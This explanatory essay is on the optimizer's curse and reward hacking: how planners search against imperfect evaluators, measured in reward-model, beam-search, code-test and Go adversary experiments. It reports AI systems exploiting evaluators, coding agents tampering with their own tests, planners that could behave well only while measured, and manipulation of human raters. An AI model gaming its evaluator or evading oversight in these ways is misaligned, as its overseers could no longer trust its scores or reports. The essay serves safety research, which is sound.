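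This is close to Yudkowsky's objection. He coined the name *Goodhart's curse* for the combination of the optimizer's curse with Goodhart's law, in which an agent that powerfully optimizes a stand-in for what people value tends to find the places where the stand-in is too high. The Bayesian remedy assumes that the prior and the error variances are correct. If either is badly wrong for some plans, a search over a very wide range will probably find them, since a plan whose errors the agent underestimates keeps too much of its inflated score.

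Suppose the errors in the example have a Student's t distribution, but the designer assumes they are normal and measures their spread correctly. The designer will then shrink every score to a quarter. The highest-scoring of 1,000 plans scores 14, so its corrected estimate is 3.5, but it is worth only 0.35. The correction also leaves the wrong plan in first place, because it shrinks every score by the same proportion.

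Yudkowsky extends the argument to an AI that is uncertain about its goal and keeps learning about it. He distinguishes what people value, the formal target the designers wrote to represent it, and the AI's estimate of that target. Learning brings the estimate closer to the formal target but does not correct a mistake in the target. In his example, designers define human values by reference to human brains. While the AI knows little about brains, it is cautious and listens when people object. Later it scans a brain, concludes that, under that definition, it should give everyone heroin, and no longer treats shouts of "stop" as evidence about its target.

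The objection is persuasive for a search wide enough to reach a serious flaw, but in a narrower search, shrinking with a rough prior can still remove much of the overrating. According to Arbital, nobody had convincingly stated the exact conditions for Goodhart's curse, and Scott Garrabrant, an alignment researcher, observed that choosing the highest score is still the best strategy when value and score are positively correlated normal variables. Thomas and Kwa's theorems supply some of the missing conditions, but only for errors that are independent of value.

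### Errors that depend on the plan

Independence means that knowing how good a plan is would not help the designer predict how badly the evaluator misjudges it. Adversarial inputs break this assumption. The evaluator overrates the crystal because it resembles diamond, so it will probably overrate the next crystal too.

A reviewer of Thomas and Kwa's post objected that an expert may judge ordinary research proposals well, but that a proposal full of superhumanly clever manipulation destroys the usual relation between rating and quality. The reviewer didn't expect the resulting error to behave like independent noise. Thomas and Kwa had already said that real cases violate the independence assumption. They thought it more interesting to show that selection can fail even when the assumption holds.

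Small departures from independence can matter a great deal. Kwa and colleagues give an example in which the evaluator is exactly right about every plan more than one standard deviation above or below the average, and makes normal errors with σ = 2 on the rest. This evaluator is never less accurate than the σ = 2 evaluator in the first table, yet it performs much worse under strong selection. Because it never overrates an excellent plan, a very high score nearly always belongs to a middling plan with a large error. Kwa and colleagues say the winner's value tends to 0. The limit should be 1, since strong selection still favours the best of the middling plans, but they are right that the value stops growing, whereas with independent errors it would grow without limit.

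If errors favour bad plans, a search can select a plan that is worse than average. In the earlier example with σ = 1, this could happen if one plan in 100,000 were a trap that scores 50 but is worth −5. A search of 10 plans almost never finds a trap, so its winner is still worth 1.1 on average. A search of 1,000 finds one about 1% of the time, which lowers the average value only from 2.3 to 2.2. A search of 1,000,000 is practically certain to find one, and its winner is then worth −5 instead of the 3.4 that the formula predicts.

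In this example the planner finds traps only by chance, and traps are rare, so a small search is unlikely to find one. A grader-optimizer that understands its evaluator isn't protected by this rarity, because it can work out what the evaluator gets wrong and write a trap as its third or fourth proposal. Counting the plans on its list would then badly understate how hard it has searched, because most of the selection happened while it was composing them.

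### Argmax over every possible plan

Turner claims that argmax over all possible plans brings on the optimizer's curse at maximum strength. If that means the largest expected error, the claim holds in the independent-error model, where the winning plan's expected error rises with every plan added. But if the errors are normal with equal variance, the winning plan's expected true value rises too, so the outcome doesn't get worse, and argmax is the best rule available. Turner's pessimism about the outcome is therefore justified only if the errors are heavy-tailed or depend on the plan.

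The formula also doesn't give a reliable estimate when n is very large. Kwa and colleagues mention more than 10²⁰⁰⁰ possible texts, counting every sequence of tokens (words or parts of words). With σ = 1, the highest-scoring of 10²⁰⁰⁰ independent plans would have an average value 68 standard deviations above the mean, which is not believable for any real plan. A normal curve describes the middle of a distribution reasonably well but is a poor guide that far out. Most of those texts are also slight variations on one another, with similar errors, so there are far fewer independent chances of a large evaluator error than there are texts.

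Rarity gives no protection when a search covers every plan. The search considers even a trap that the system would propose once in a trillion attempts, and chooses it if it has the highest score. Safety then depends on the size of the evaluator's worst errors. If no score is wrong by more than B in either direction, the chosen plan's value is at most 2B below that of the truly best plan, because the chosen plan scores at least as high. If B is small, argmax over all plans is safe. But if one terrible plan has an error large enough to give it the highest score, argmax will choose it every time, however accurate the evaluator is about the rest.

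So Turner's claim depends on whether an evaluator of long, real-world plans can keep its worst error small. He thinks that for any simple evaluator there is probably a plan that it wrongly rates highly, but the optimizer's curse cannot establish this. The claim also covers only the extreme case. A planner that compares a few hundred ordinary proposals is far from that case, as long as no part of the planner is optimizing proposals to maximize the evaluator's error.

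## Measuring the effect in systems that search

To calculate the size of the optimizer's curse, a designer has to know the distribution of the evaluator's errors and whether they depend on how good a plan is. Few designers know either, but they can measure the effect with a second, better judge that the planner has no access to. They run the search at several strengths, for example with 1, 10, 100 and 1,000 plans, and plot the scores that the evaluator and the second judge give the winning plans.

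For the diamond planner, the second judge could be a laboratory that tries each winning plan on a small scale and tests the stones. If both scores rise, more search is still worthwhile, even if the evaluator increasingly overrates the winners. If the evaluator's score rises while the laboratory's stays level, the extra search is only selecting for the evaluator's errors. If the laboratory's score falls, the planner is choosing worse plans than it would with less search.

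The laboratory tests only the winners, so it is usable even when it is much too slow or expensive to guide the search. Designers also have to keep its results out of the design process. If they try fifty settings and keep the one with the best laboratory result, they have selected for the laboratory's errors too, and they need fresh tests to learn how good that setting is.

Measuring true quality at two or three search strengths is not enough. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) describes four possible curves for true quality as selection gets stronger: a steady rise, a rise and then a fall, a fall and then a rise, and a steady fall. It calls the point where a rise turns into a fall the hacking threshold. A designer who stops measuring before that point will mistake a rise and then a fall for a steady rise.

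### An agent trained in its own simulator

In an early example, Ha and Schmidhuber (*World Models*, 2018) used a version of the shooting game Doom in which the player dodges fireballs and scores one point for each time step survived, up to 2,100. They recorded 10,000 games of random play and trained a neural network to predict what would happen next. They then trained a small controller entirely inside this learned simulator, which served as the evaluator, and used the real game as a second evaluation.

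In early runs the controller learned to move in a way that kept the simulated monsters from firing. If a fireball began to form anyway, the controller could make it vanish by moving. These tricks worked only in the simulator, which had been trained on random play and predicted badly in situations that such play rarely reached. The controller could also read the simulator's internal state, which made the faults easier to find. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) retells the case and describes such an agent as optimizing against the quirks of a neural network.

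Ha and Schmidhuber then varied the simulator's *temperature*, which sets how random its predictions are. They trained a controller at each temperature and averaged its score over 100 real games.

| Temperature | Score in the simulator | Score in the real game |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 2,086 | 193 |
| 0.50 | 2,060 | 196 |
| 1.00 | 1,145 | 868 |
| 1.15 | 918 | 1,092 |
| 1.30 | 732 | 753 |

Random moves score 210 in the real game, so the two controllers with almost perfect simulated scores had learned nothing useful for playing it. Ha and Schmidhuber say that low-temperature training did worse than random play, but the difference is small compared with the variation between games.

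Clever exploitation only partly explains the top row. At a temperature of 0.10 the simulated monsters never fired, whatever the controller did, so almost any behaviour earned the maximum score. A higher temperature brought the fireballs back and made the simulator's faults harder to exploit. At 1.15 the simulator was harder than the real game, and the controller did better in the real game than in training. At 1.30 it was harder still, and the controller learned a less risky strategy, which scored lower on average in the real game but varied less between games. The experiment shows how badly an evaluator can mislead, but it varied the evaluator and not the amount of search, so it doesn't show how the effect changes with search strength.

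### Reward models of different sizes

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured such curves using language models from the GPT-3 family. The experiment needed too many judgements for people to serve as the second judge, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters (adjustable numbers) instead. This model labelled the better answer in each of 100,000 pairs, and they trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on those labels. They then optimized a language model's answers against a small reward model and scored the results with the large one.

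The experiments used two optimization methods. *Best-of-n* selection generates n answers and returns the one with the highest score. *Reinforcement learning* changes the language model itself so that it tends to write higher-scoring answers. With both methods, the score from the large model rose at first and later fell, while the score from the small model kept rising.

Gao and colleagues fitted a curve to each method. Let d be the square root of the KL divergence between the optimized answers and the original ones, and let R be the average gain in the large model's score. Then

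best-of-n: R = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: R = d(α − β log d)

Here α describes the gain from early optimization, and β describes how fast the evaluator's errors reduce it. Both depend on the method and the evaluator. For best-of-n, the gain has slope α − 2βd, so it peaks at d = α/(2β), where it equals α²/(4β). For reinforcement learning, it peaks at d = exp(α/β − 1).

Suppose α = 1 and β = 0.2. Best-of-n then peaks at d = 2.5 (6.25 nats), which is reached by picking the best of about 1,400 answers. If a better evaluator halves β, the peak moves to d = 5 (25 nats), which would take about 200 billion answers. No one will generate that many answers to one question, so in practice more search would always help.

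Gao and colleagues chose the form of the best-of-n curve from data up to n = 1,000, and it then correctly predicted the results up to n = 60,000. They acknowledge that their reinforcement-learning formula can't be right for very small d, where it gives an infinite slope.

Larger reward models gave better results. The coefficients changed smoothly with reward model size, and for reinforcement learning a single α fitted every size while β fell as the reward model grew. More training data also helped, although reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 labelled pairs were hardly better than chance. The size of the language model that wrote the answers made less difference. A 6-billion-parameter language model gained less from optimization than one with 1.2 billion, but both peaked at about the same KL divergence, and the small reward model overrated both by about the same amount. Gao and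 colleagues had expected the larger language model to exploit the reward model sooner. They compared only two sizes, so this is weak evidence that more capable planners are no more dangerous.

Gao and colleagues also found that KL divergence is a poor way to compare methods, because reinforcement learning required far more of it than best-of-n for the same improvement. The two methods looked more alike when they plotted one reward model's score against the other's.

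Gao and colleagues attribute the fall mostly to answers unlike those in the reward model's training data. If longer answers were always better in that data, for instance, the reward model may keep rewarding length after it has stopped helping. Independent, normally distributed errors can't explain the fall, because with such errors more selection always raises the average value.

The synthetic judge was trained on people's choices, and people sometimes prefer an answer that only looks good. If the large and small reward models share a mistake, the experiment counts it as success, so the curves may understate the harm by human standards. A later paper, *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024), covers methods that train a language model on people's preferences without a separate reward model, and measures quality by GPT-4's verdicts. The reinforcement-learning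 curve also fitted those results, with half the error of a quadratic.

### Search over a model's reasoning

Language models can also search while they answer. For mathematics and multiple-choice questions, the second judge is the answer key. A common method is *beam search*, which keeps several partial answers, extends each in several ways at every step, and discards all but the highest-scoring ones. The number it keeps is the beam width.

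Experiments from 2025 and 2026 show that wider search can help or hurt the same model, depending on the evaluator. In *More Test-Time Compute Can Hurt*, Dalal, Hallak and colleagues (2026) ran the same beam search with each of two evaluators on 5,975 questions in ten subjects. The evaluators were the language model's own confidence in its text and a *process reward model*, a network trained to judge whether each step of a solution is correct. The table shows the change in accuracy, in percentage points, from no search to a beam width of 4.

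| Language model | Scored by its own confidence | Scored by a process reward model |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | about 0 | +3.4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | −5.4 | +6.2 |
| Mistral 7B | −3.9 | +8.9 |

These models are small, and widths above 4 took too much computing time to test, so nobody knows where the right-hand column would peak. *The Art of Scaling Test-Time Compute for Large Language Models* (Agarwal, Sengupta and Chakraborty, 2025) tested eight open models, including larger ones such as DeepSeek-R1, GPT-OSS-120B and a Qwen3 model with 235 billion parameters. It also used each model's own probabilities to guide the beam. A wider beam never improved accuracy on competition mathematics or graduate-level science questions. DeepSeek-R1's accuracy dropped sharply at widths above 2, and GPT-OSS-120B's stayed flat or declined.

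The beam search failed because a probable sentence isn't necessarily a correct one, and a wider beam favors probable sentences more strongly. The extra computing time did not cause the failure. In the same experiments, accuracy rose with the computing budget when Agarwal and colleagues used the best strategy for each type of model, such as generating many solutions and taking a majority vote among the shortest.

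A trained evaluator can also fail if the search is large enough. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) reports that best-of-n accuracy on school mathematics problems rose and then fell as n increased, while accuracy kept improving for a version that scored answers more pessimistically.

*Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems* (Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada, 2026) explains this rise and fall by treating selection as a contest between the best-scoring correct answer and the best-scoring wrong one. The result depends mainly on which group scores higher on average when the list is short, and on which group has the more extreme scores when it is long. If the scores in each group are normally distributed, and correct answers score higher on average but wrong answers vary more, accuracy first rises and then falls towards zero as the list grows.

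For example, suppose a model answers correctly half the time. Its correct answers score 1 on average with a standard deviation of 1, and its wrong answers score 0 on average with a standard deviation of 1.5. The highest-scoring of 5 answers is correct about 65% of the time, but the highest-scoring of 100 is correct about 45% of the time, and the highest-scoring of 1,000 about 21%. If the correct answers' scores varied at least as much as the wrong ones', accuracy would keep rising towards 100%. So a longer search can be harmful when errors are larger for bad plans, but not when errors are normally distributed and equally large for all plans, as in the simplest version of the optimizer's curse.

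This also exposes a weakness in the theory that Dalal and colleagues offer for their results. They calculate that a search can usefully compare up to

1 + exp(Δ²/2σ²)

candidates, where Δ is the difference in quality between correct and incorrect candidates and σ is the standard deviation of the evaluator's error. If Δ equals σ, the limit is between two and three. If Δ is 2.33 times σ, it is 16. But the formula assumes that a list contains one correct candidate however long it gets. They present this as a worst case, and it is a severe one. If longer lists contain proportionally more correct candidates, equal normal errors never make more search harmful. The losses in the middle column of the table therefore probably come from errors that favour particular kinds of wrong answer.

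### Earlier results for learned verifiers

The recent experiments build on earlier work that used trained evaluators, called verifiers, to search for solutions. In *Scaling LLM Test-Time Compute Optimally*, Snell, Lee and colleagues (2024) searched with a process reward model and a version of Google's PaLM 2, generating up to 256 solutions to each competition problem. They sorted the problems into five difficulty levels by how often the language model solved them unaided.

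On the two easiest levels, beam search got worse as the budget grew. On the next two, it consistently beat best-of-n, and on the hardest level no method helped much. Snell and colleagues suggest that on an easy problem the verifier is mostly right, so a stronger search mainly amplifies its remaining quirks. On a harder problem, the language model seldom finds a correct solution alone, but search can guide it towards one.

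The search exploited the verifier by selecting some solutions that ended in repetitive steps that added nothing, and others that were only one or two steps long. The most elaborate method, which looked several steps ahead before scoring, performed worst for the compute it used. Snell and colleagues also tried training their verifier on a public dataset of GPT-4 solutions labelled by people. Even best-of-n easily exploited the resulting verifier, probably because PaLM 2's solutions differ from GPT-4's.

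*Scaling Flaws of Verifier-Guided Search in Mathematical Reasoning* (Yu, Li and Wang, 2025) seems to contradict the finding about difficulty. It compared verifier-guided beam search with generating solutions independently. Beam search did better when each method produced one solution, but independent generation overtook it as the number grew. On competition mathematics, with a verifier that predicted whether a partial solution would end in the right answer, independent generation overtook beam search at 4 solutions. At 32, beam search was about 20 percentage points behind, and it generally fell further behind on harder problems. In 77% to 89% of the failed searches, the verifier had at some step discarded every partial solution that could still have succeeded.

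Snell and colleagues counted how often the final chosen answer was right, and used the verifier in both methods they compared. Yu and colleagues instead counted a problem as solved if any generated solution was right, as though a perfect judge would pick it out. Search guided by a verifier can therefore improve the final answer to a hard problem while still discarding many correct solutions. Which result matters to a designer depends on whether something reliable will check the solutions the search keeps.

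### When more search keeps helping

Programs are easy to check because a computer can run them on test cases, but a wrong program may pass. In *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024) took a set of programming tasks and generated at least 200 programs per task with each of several language models. They used the short tests that come with the tasks as the evaluator, and a much fuller set of hidden tests as the second judge. One accepted program was supposed to pick out the positive numbers from a list. It failed on decimals, but passed the short tests because they contained only whole numbers.

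A simple calculation shows the limit this puts on search. Suppose each attempt at a task has a chance c of being correct and a chance f of being wrong but passing the tests. If the planner keeps trying until something passes, the accepted program is correct with probability

c / (c + f)

however many attempts it makes. With c = 10% and f = 5%, that is two-thirds. Stroebl and colleagues found that weaker models produced more of these false passes, so some could not match a single attempt by GPT-4o even with unlimited retries.

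Extra attempts can do harm if a faulty program is worse than none. When Stroebl and colleagues counted a faulty program that passed as four times as bad as a correct one was good, the best number of attempts was five or fewer for all four models they examined. The planner solves the easy tasks in its first few attempts and then mostly retries hard ones, where a program that passes is more likely to be wrong. The effect was much milder for some families of models than for others, and the researchers could not explain why.

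If f is zero, the limit disappears. A proof checker, a program that verifies each step of a formal mathematical proof, accepts no invalid proofs. It may fail to confirm a valid one, but then the planner can try again. The chance of at least one success in n independent attempts is 1 − (1 − c)ⁿ. If each attempt succeeds 1% of the time, 100 attempts succeed about 63% of the time and 500 more than 99%. Every extra attempt helps, because the checker rejects all the wrong answers.

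That guarantee covers only what the checker verifies. If someone has translated a theorem into formal language incorrectly, the planner may prove the wrong theorem. Many goals, including finding a good plan for making diamonds, have no formal statement for a program to verify. For these goals, more search helps as long as the evaluator still gives its highest scores mostly to good plans, as the process reward model did in the narrow searches.

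### When there is no better judge

When the evaluator is already the best judge available, a designer can use the method of Gao and colleagues. The designer treats this evaluator's verdicts as correct, trains weaker evaluators on them, and measures how much search against each weaker evaluator it takes before the results start to get worse, as judged by the best one. If that amount rises steadily as the evaluators improve, the trend gives a rough idea of how much search the best evaluator can withstand. The method can't reveal the best evaluator's own mistakes.

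Yano and colleagues propose a check that needs no answer key. The system fits two overlapping normal curves to the scores of its candidate answers, and assumes that the curve with the higher average belongs to the correct ones. If the lower curve is wider, the best wrong answer will eventually overtake the best correct one. Write μ and s for the average and standard deviation of each curve. The highest of n scores is roughly μ + s√(2 log n), and setting the two maxima equal gives

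n* = exp( (μ_correct − μ_wrong)² / 2(s_wrong − s_correct)² )

The system stops generating answers at n*. In the example with standard deviations of 1 and 1.5, n* is about 7, close to the true peak at 5. But if the wrong answers' standard deviation is 1.25 instead, n* is almost 3,000, so a small error in fitting the curves can change n* greatly. The curves are also fitted mostly to middling scores, while n* depends on the extreme ones. Worse, if the evaluator prefers wrong answers on average, the system will label the two groups the wrong way round.

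Dalal and colleagues recommend looking at the margins between candidates' scores and running small pilot comparisons before widening a search. People can also read the winning plans. They would easily notice the repetitive endings and two-line solutions that Snell and colleagues found, but they might miss a more skilful deception.

### Planners that do not try to fool the evaluator

None of the planners in these experiments understood its evaluator and set out to deceive it. The Doom controller was a single layer of 1,088 numbers, adjusted by trial and error until the simulated score went up. Best-of-n selection found only the errors that turned up by chance. Reinforcement learning pushed the GPT-3 models towards whatever the reward model overrated, but Gao and colleagues thought these models were too weak to manipulate it deliberately, and they warn that their curves may not hold for models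 that can. People who craft attacks on language-model judges, and coding agents that tamper with their own tests, come closer to the case that worries Turner.

The experiments therefore support the claim that selection finds an evaluator's errors without anyone intending it. They provide much less evidence about a grader-optimizer that understands its evaluator. A measured hacking threshold applies only to the planner and evaluator tested, so a designer who replaces either has to measure again. Even then, a planner that could detect when the second judge was scoring it might behave well only during the measurement.

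## Deciding whether the evaluator can be made hard to fool

When a planner finds its evaluator's errors, the obvious remedy is to keep the search and fix the evaluator. Gao and colleagues' larger reward models withstood more optimization, but a planner that studies its evaluator will look for any errors that remain. Turner thinks designers should abandon this remedy for an agent whose main aim is a high score. Shah thinks Turner has not shown that fixing the evaluator is worse than the alternatives.

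Competition between AIs is another reason to hope the remedy makes thorough search safe. Wei Dai, a computer engineer and cryptographer who joined the debate over Turner's argument, expects an AI that searches less thoroughly to lose to one that has equal resources and searches as hard as it can. Turner thinks Dai has this backwards, because an agent that considers every plan must also spend effort protecting its evaluator from plans that would fool it.

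### Why Turner expects every evaluator to fail

The number of possible plans grows exponentially with their length. An agent that chooses among 10 actions at each of 50 steps has 10⁵⁰ plans. If only one in 10²⁰ would fool the evaluator, there are still 10³⁰ that would. Longer plans in a richer setting also allow more ways to manipulate the evaluator. Turner thinks it would be far easier to make a viewer feel compelled to give an absurdly high score by arranging real events than by arranging a video game, because real events can play on the viewer's insecurities and bad memories.

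This arithmetic is enough to worry a designer who uses argmax over all plans. Any other planner still has to find one of the bad plans, so Turner relies on a different argument for those planners. He thinks the common assumption that checking a plan is easier than devising it fails when the planner knows how the evaluator works and designs its plans to get past it. In 2022 he gave personal estimates, not derived from data, of about 95% that nobody would train an evaluator that was secure against planners of its own level, and about 90% even if the evaluator was somewhat smarter.

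He gives three evaluators for the diamond AI, with a way to defeat each.

| How the evaluator scores a plan | What could defeat it |
|---|---|
| People with enhanced abilities think for 5,000 years about how many diamonds the plan will yield in the next century | A sequence of actions that impairs their thinking, so that they stop early and write down a huge number |
| A model predicts the world in 100 years, and a formula counts the diamond crystals | Diamonds that exist only briefly, an error in the prediction, or something else that satisfies the formula |
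| A model with a humanlike concept of diamond responds more strongly the more diamonds it foresees | Objects that activate the concept more strongly than real diamonds do |

Turner noticed that choosing an easier goal does not seem to make the evaluator harder to fool. A powerful planner could exploit an evaluator of flower planting or noughts and crosses just as it could exploit an evaluator of human values, because it would target flaws in the evaluator and could ignore the task itself. He infers that the difficulty comes from the design rather than the goal. In *Inner and outer alignment decompose one hard problem into two extremely hard problems*, he calls robust grading "unnecessary, extremely hard, and unnatural". Whether it is unnecessary depends on the other remedies, but a designer can assess its difficulty separately.

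An evaluator may score inconsistently even if nobody manipulates it. Turner imagines being a simulated judge rating the kindness of a plan to help at a soup kitchen. He doesn't know whether to write 20 or 0.1, because he can't see what other copies of him wrote about a plan for political activism. The planner can compare the scores, so it can favor a plan just because a generous copy scored it. Showing every copy the same few reference plans would probably reduce this error, but it would not stop deliberate manipulation.

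### Proposed repairs

Turner and his readers discussed several ways to strengthen the evaluator.

| Repair | Turner's answer |
|---|---|
| Improve the planner and evaluator together, so that the planner never gets ahead | At every level the planner would still be designing plans to get past this evaluator |
| Use many different evaluators and prefer plans on which they agree | None of them has the goal itself, and the planner now tries to fool them all |
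| Penalise the planner for thinking about the evaluator's weaknesses | Designers would have to read the planner's thoughts, and it could fool whatever reads them |
| Give the lowest score to any plan that looks suspicious | The test for suspicion becomes part of the evaluator, and must work on every plan |
| Define the class of adversarial plans and forbid it | The planner would look for plans that fool the definition, and over ten years of research have not produced one |

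The reader who suggested the last repair was not satisfied by the appeal to history, replying that very few researchers had worked on the problem and that most inventions look unlikely until someone makes them. That is a fair reply, but it doesn't tell a designer how to build an evaluator that is hard to fool.

The value of several evaluators depends on how many mistakes they share. Suppose each of K evaluators makes errors with standard deviation σ, and a fraction r of the error variance comes from mistakes common to them all. The average of their scores has an error variance of

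σ²(r + (1 − r)/K).

In the earlier example with normal errors, σ = 2 and 1,000 plans, the winning plan was worth 1.4. Averaging ten evaluators with no shared mistakes raises this to 2.7. If the evaluators share half their error variance, ten of them raise it to only 1.8, and adding more can't raise it above 1.9. Looking for disagreement doesn't help with the shared mistakes, because the evaluators all make the same ones. The reader who proposed the ensemble suspected that a superintelligence would find a way around it anyway.

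### The case for an evaluator that is good enough

Shah accepts that a planner will exploit errors it can find, but he thinks an evaluator can have errors as long as it is good enough that this particular planner can't exploit them. He thinks Turner's examples are persuasive mainly because they pair a brilliant planner with an evaluator that isn't very competent.

They also give the evaluator too little information. Someone who sees only a finished plan to make a certain DNA sequence and release it in a pond can hardly tell what the plan is for, while the planner knows why it chose that sequence. Alignment researchers use the term *informed oversight* for the problem of judging an AI's output with access to what the AI knew. Shah would show the evaluator all the reasoning behind a plan, and perhaps the planner's whole training history. An overseer might then see that the planner had pursued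 the goal in the normal way, and approve the plan without being able to predict its exact consequences.

An evaluator could also try to stop the AI from becoming too intelligent for it to judge. Shah would have it reject any plan that made the AI much more intelligent without improving the evaluator to match, and approve plans that made the evaluator wiser. If it were unsure whether diamonds or sapphires were better, it could give its highest score to a plan that helped it find out. This is less demanding than judging everything a more intelligent planner might later propose. But the evaluator must still recognise plans that would make the AI much more intelligent, which is easier when the AI proposes to buy a data centre than when it gradually learns from its work.

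Dai suggested another way for an evaluator to avoid judgements it can't make safely. Given 5,000 years to assess a plan, he would spend the first 4,999 improving himself and his AI helpers without looking at the plan. If he still wasn't sure he could evaluate it safely, he would return an error. Turner replied that the planner would still defeat him unless the whole procedure was perfectly robust.

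Turner's reply is right if Dai has to read a plan to find out that it is dangerous. But an evaluator can reject some plans on grounds that no argument in the plan can affect, such as its length or a form that the designers have not approved. These checks will also reject good plans.

Dai's other argument concerns funders in the effective altruism movement, which tries to do as much good as possible with charitable resources. These funders read many proposals, some of them written to exploit their judgement. They recognise the danger and try to make their evaluation process harder to fool, and nobody concludes that grant-making is doomed.

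Turner agreed that they should, since the world already contains people who want money and status. But someone building a charitable system from scratch would be foolish to fill it with agents that wanted only high ratings from funders, especially if those agents might one day be able to write out the funders' judgement as a program. The grant-making example therefore shows that evaluation can be useful even when people try to game it, but it doesn't give a designer a reason to build agents that would.

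A participant who sided with Turner made a similar point about informed oversight. Even if researchers could read an AI's thoughts perfectly, a planner that wanted high scores would still want high scores, and its overseers would have to restrain it whenever it ran. Shah answered that he cares about what happens in the world, not about what the agent cares about.

Access to the planner's reasoning is most useful when the planner can't tailor it. If the evaluator scores the reasoning along with the plan, a planner that pursues a high score has an incentive to write reasoning that reads well. Shah's proposal therefore needs a way to check that the recorded reasoning produced the plan. Shah doesn't claim that any of this is easy. Turner guessed that he would call it extremely hard to get good results from an agent that pursues scores, while Shah would call it very hard.

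### Attacks on a superhuman Go program

The board game Go is a test of whether an evaluator becomes hard to fool as it becomes more capable. KataGo, the strongest Go program available to the public, contains a neural network that suggests moves and estimates the chance of winning from any position. Its tree search uses these estimates to look ahead. Researchers measure the amount of search in *visits*, roughly the number of positions the program examines before each move.

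Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained an adversary program by having it play repeatedly against a frozen copy of the Go program KataGo. The adversary could run KataGo's network on any position but had no access to its weights. Their first adversary won 99.9% of its games against KataGo playing without search, after training with 0.13% of the computing power used to train KataGo. It won by tricking KataGo into passing too early, which ended the game.

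The researchers then forbade KataGo to pass while passing could still change the result, and this adversary lost all 1,000 games. When they trained a new adversary against the patched program, it found a more serious weakness. The new adversary got KataGo to build a large ring of stones, then captured the ring. KataGo typically estimated its chance of winning at above 99% for most of the game, and often detected the danger only one move before the capture.

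The new adversary also beat the unpatched program, and more search reduced its advantage only slowly.

| KataGo's visits per move | Games won by the adversary |
|---|---|
| No search | 100% |
| 4,096 | 97% |
| 1,000,000 | 82% |
| 10,000,000 | 72% |

Wang and colleagues estimate that KataGo is already much stronger than the best human players at 4,096 visits. At 10 million visits, it needs over an hour per move on good consumer hardware. The last two rows of the table come from only 50 games each. The adversary loses to human amateurs, and training it took about 14% as much computing power as training KataGo. KataGo lost to it despite being far better at Go, which weakens the case for relying on an evaluator that is more capable than the planner.

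An ensemble of Go programs might have given some protection, because an attack tuned to one program does not transfer well to others. Without further training, the adversary won only 6.1% of its games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo. But the programs share the weakness. A human expert who had studied the adversary's games used the same trick to beat KataGo and Leela Zero, and other people have beaten several more programs with it.

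### Attempts to defend it

KataGo's developers responded with *adversarial training*, training a system on examples of the attacks against it. From December 2022, they started 0.08% of its practice games from positions where the ring attack was under way. The old adversary soon stopped winning, but after Wang and colleagues trained it further against the improved network, it won 47% of games at 4,096 visits.

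Tseng, McLean and colleagues tested three defences more thoroughly in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (2024). They attacked later versions of KataGo, which had trained on many more such positions. They ran nine rounds in which an adversary found an attack and KataGo learned to resist it. They also trained a new Go program on a vision transformer, a different kind of neural network, in case the weakness came from the usual kind. They trained new adversaries against each defence.

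| Defence | Games won by a fresh adversary, at 65,536 visits |
|---|---|
| Practice on ring positions (KataGo, May 2024) | 56% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | 42% |
| Vision transformer | 78% |

All three adversaries used a version of the ring attack. The differences between versions are subtle to a person and make the attack no harder to resist, but a defence learned against one version did not carry over to the next. Another adversary found an unrelated weakness, in which KataGo gives away two stones for no reason. This adversary won 91% of games at 512 visits against the network of December 2023.

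The defences did have some effect. Nine rounds of training produced a program that lost only a few per cent of its games to the adversaries it had already met. One fresh adversary, trained with less than 5% of the defender's computing power, won 81% of games at 512 visits but only 4% at 4,096. The adversary that still won 42% at 65,536 visits was trained with 26% of the defender's computing power. Tseng and colleagues conclude that a program needs little computing power to learn to resist a fixed attack, and that training against a large enough collection of attacks might protect a Go program completely. The obstacle is building that collection, since finding the attacks took 18 times as much computing power as learning to resist them.

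In all these experiments the attacker was a separate program. KataGo's own search was not aimed at fooling its network, and more search made KataGo harder to beat. The results are therefore evidence of what happens to an evaluator when a separate program attacks it, rather than examples of a planner exploiting its own evaluator. A grader-optimizer that can run its evaluator as often as it likes has the same access that the Go adversary had, and it may understand the evaluator far better. A planner that gets only one score for each plan, from an evaluator it can't copy, is in a much worse position to find exploits.

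### Language models as judges

Tseng and colleagues chose Go because it should favour the defender. The program plays far better than any human, an attacker can make only legal moves, and the program trains to beat a hostile opponent. A language model that judges plans has none of these advantages to the same degree. A planner can send it any text, and the judge may be less competent in the subject than the planner.

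Broad knowledge might, however, help a judge recognise a trick that a narrow program would miss. FAR.AI, a research non-profit whose staff also worked on both Go studies, doubted this in *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems*, partly because Ziegler and colleagues had found in 2022 that language models were still exploitable after a good deal of adversarial training. FAR.AI also rated the risk of exploitation high both for reward models and for *debate*, in which AIs argue opposing sides before a judge. Debate may expose a trick that would have fooled a person working alone, but it can't expose one that also fools the opposing AI.

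Giving a judge many assistants creates a different problem, because one corrupted answer can spread through all the reasoning that depends on it. This can happen when a model answers a hard question by putting smaller questions to copies of itself, even though it has a reason to avoid questions that would confuse them. Turner's panel of enhanced humans could fail in the same way, since they would presumably also divide up their work.

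In 2023, FAR.AI gave a 20% chance that researchers would solve the problem of adversarial attacks before AI transforms society, 45% that they would do so afterwards and 35% that they never would. It defined "solved" as meaning only that nobody could in practice exploit a system to cause a catastrophe. The problem would still count as solved if an attacker could always trick an AI into handing over an extra 10% in a trade. This is a much lower standard than the perfect evaluator that argmax over all plans seems to require, and closer to the one Shah has in mind. The estimates are subjective and more than three years old.

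More suitable training data and more cautious scores can help against planners that don't study the evaluator. They helped in the experiments on mathematics problems, and designers can measure whether they help.

### When strengthening the evaluator is a reasonable bet

Relying on a hard-to-fool evaluator looks most promising when the planner can't practise against it. Designers can limit how many scores the planner receives and keep copies of the evaluator away from it. They can also update the evaluator while an attack is still developing, a defence that Tseng and colleagues suggested but did not test. Keeping the evaluator secret is weak protection on its own, because attacks developed against one system sometimes work on another, as the ring attack did between Go programs.

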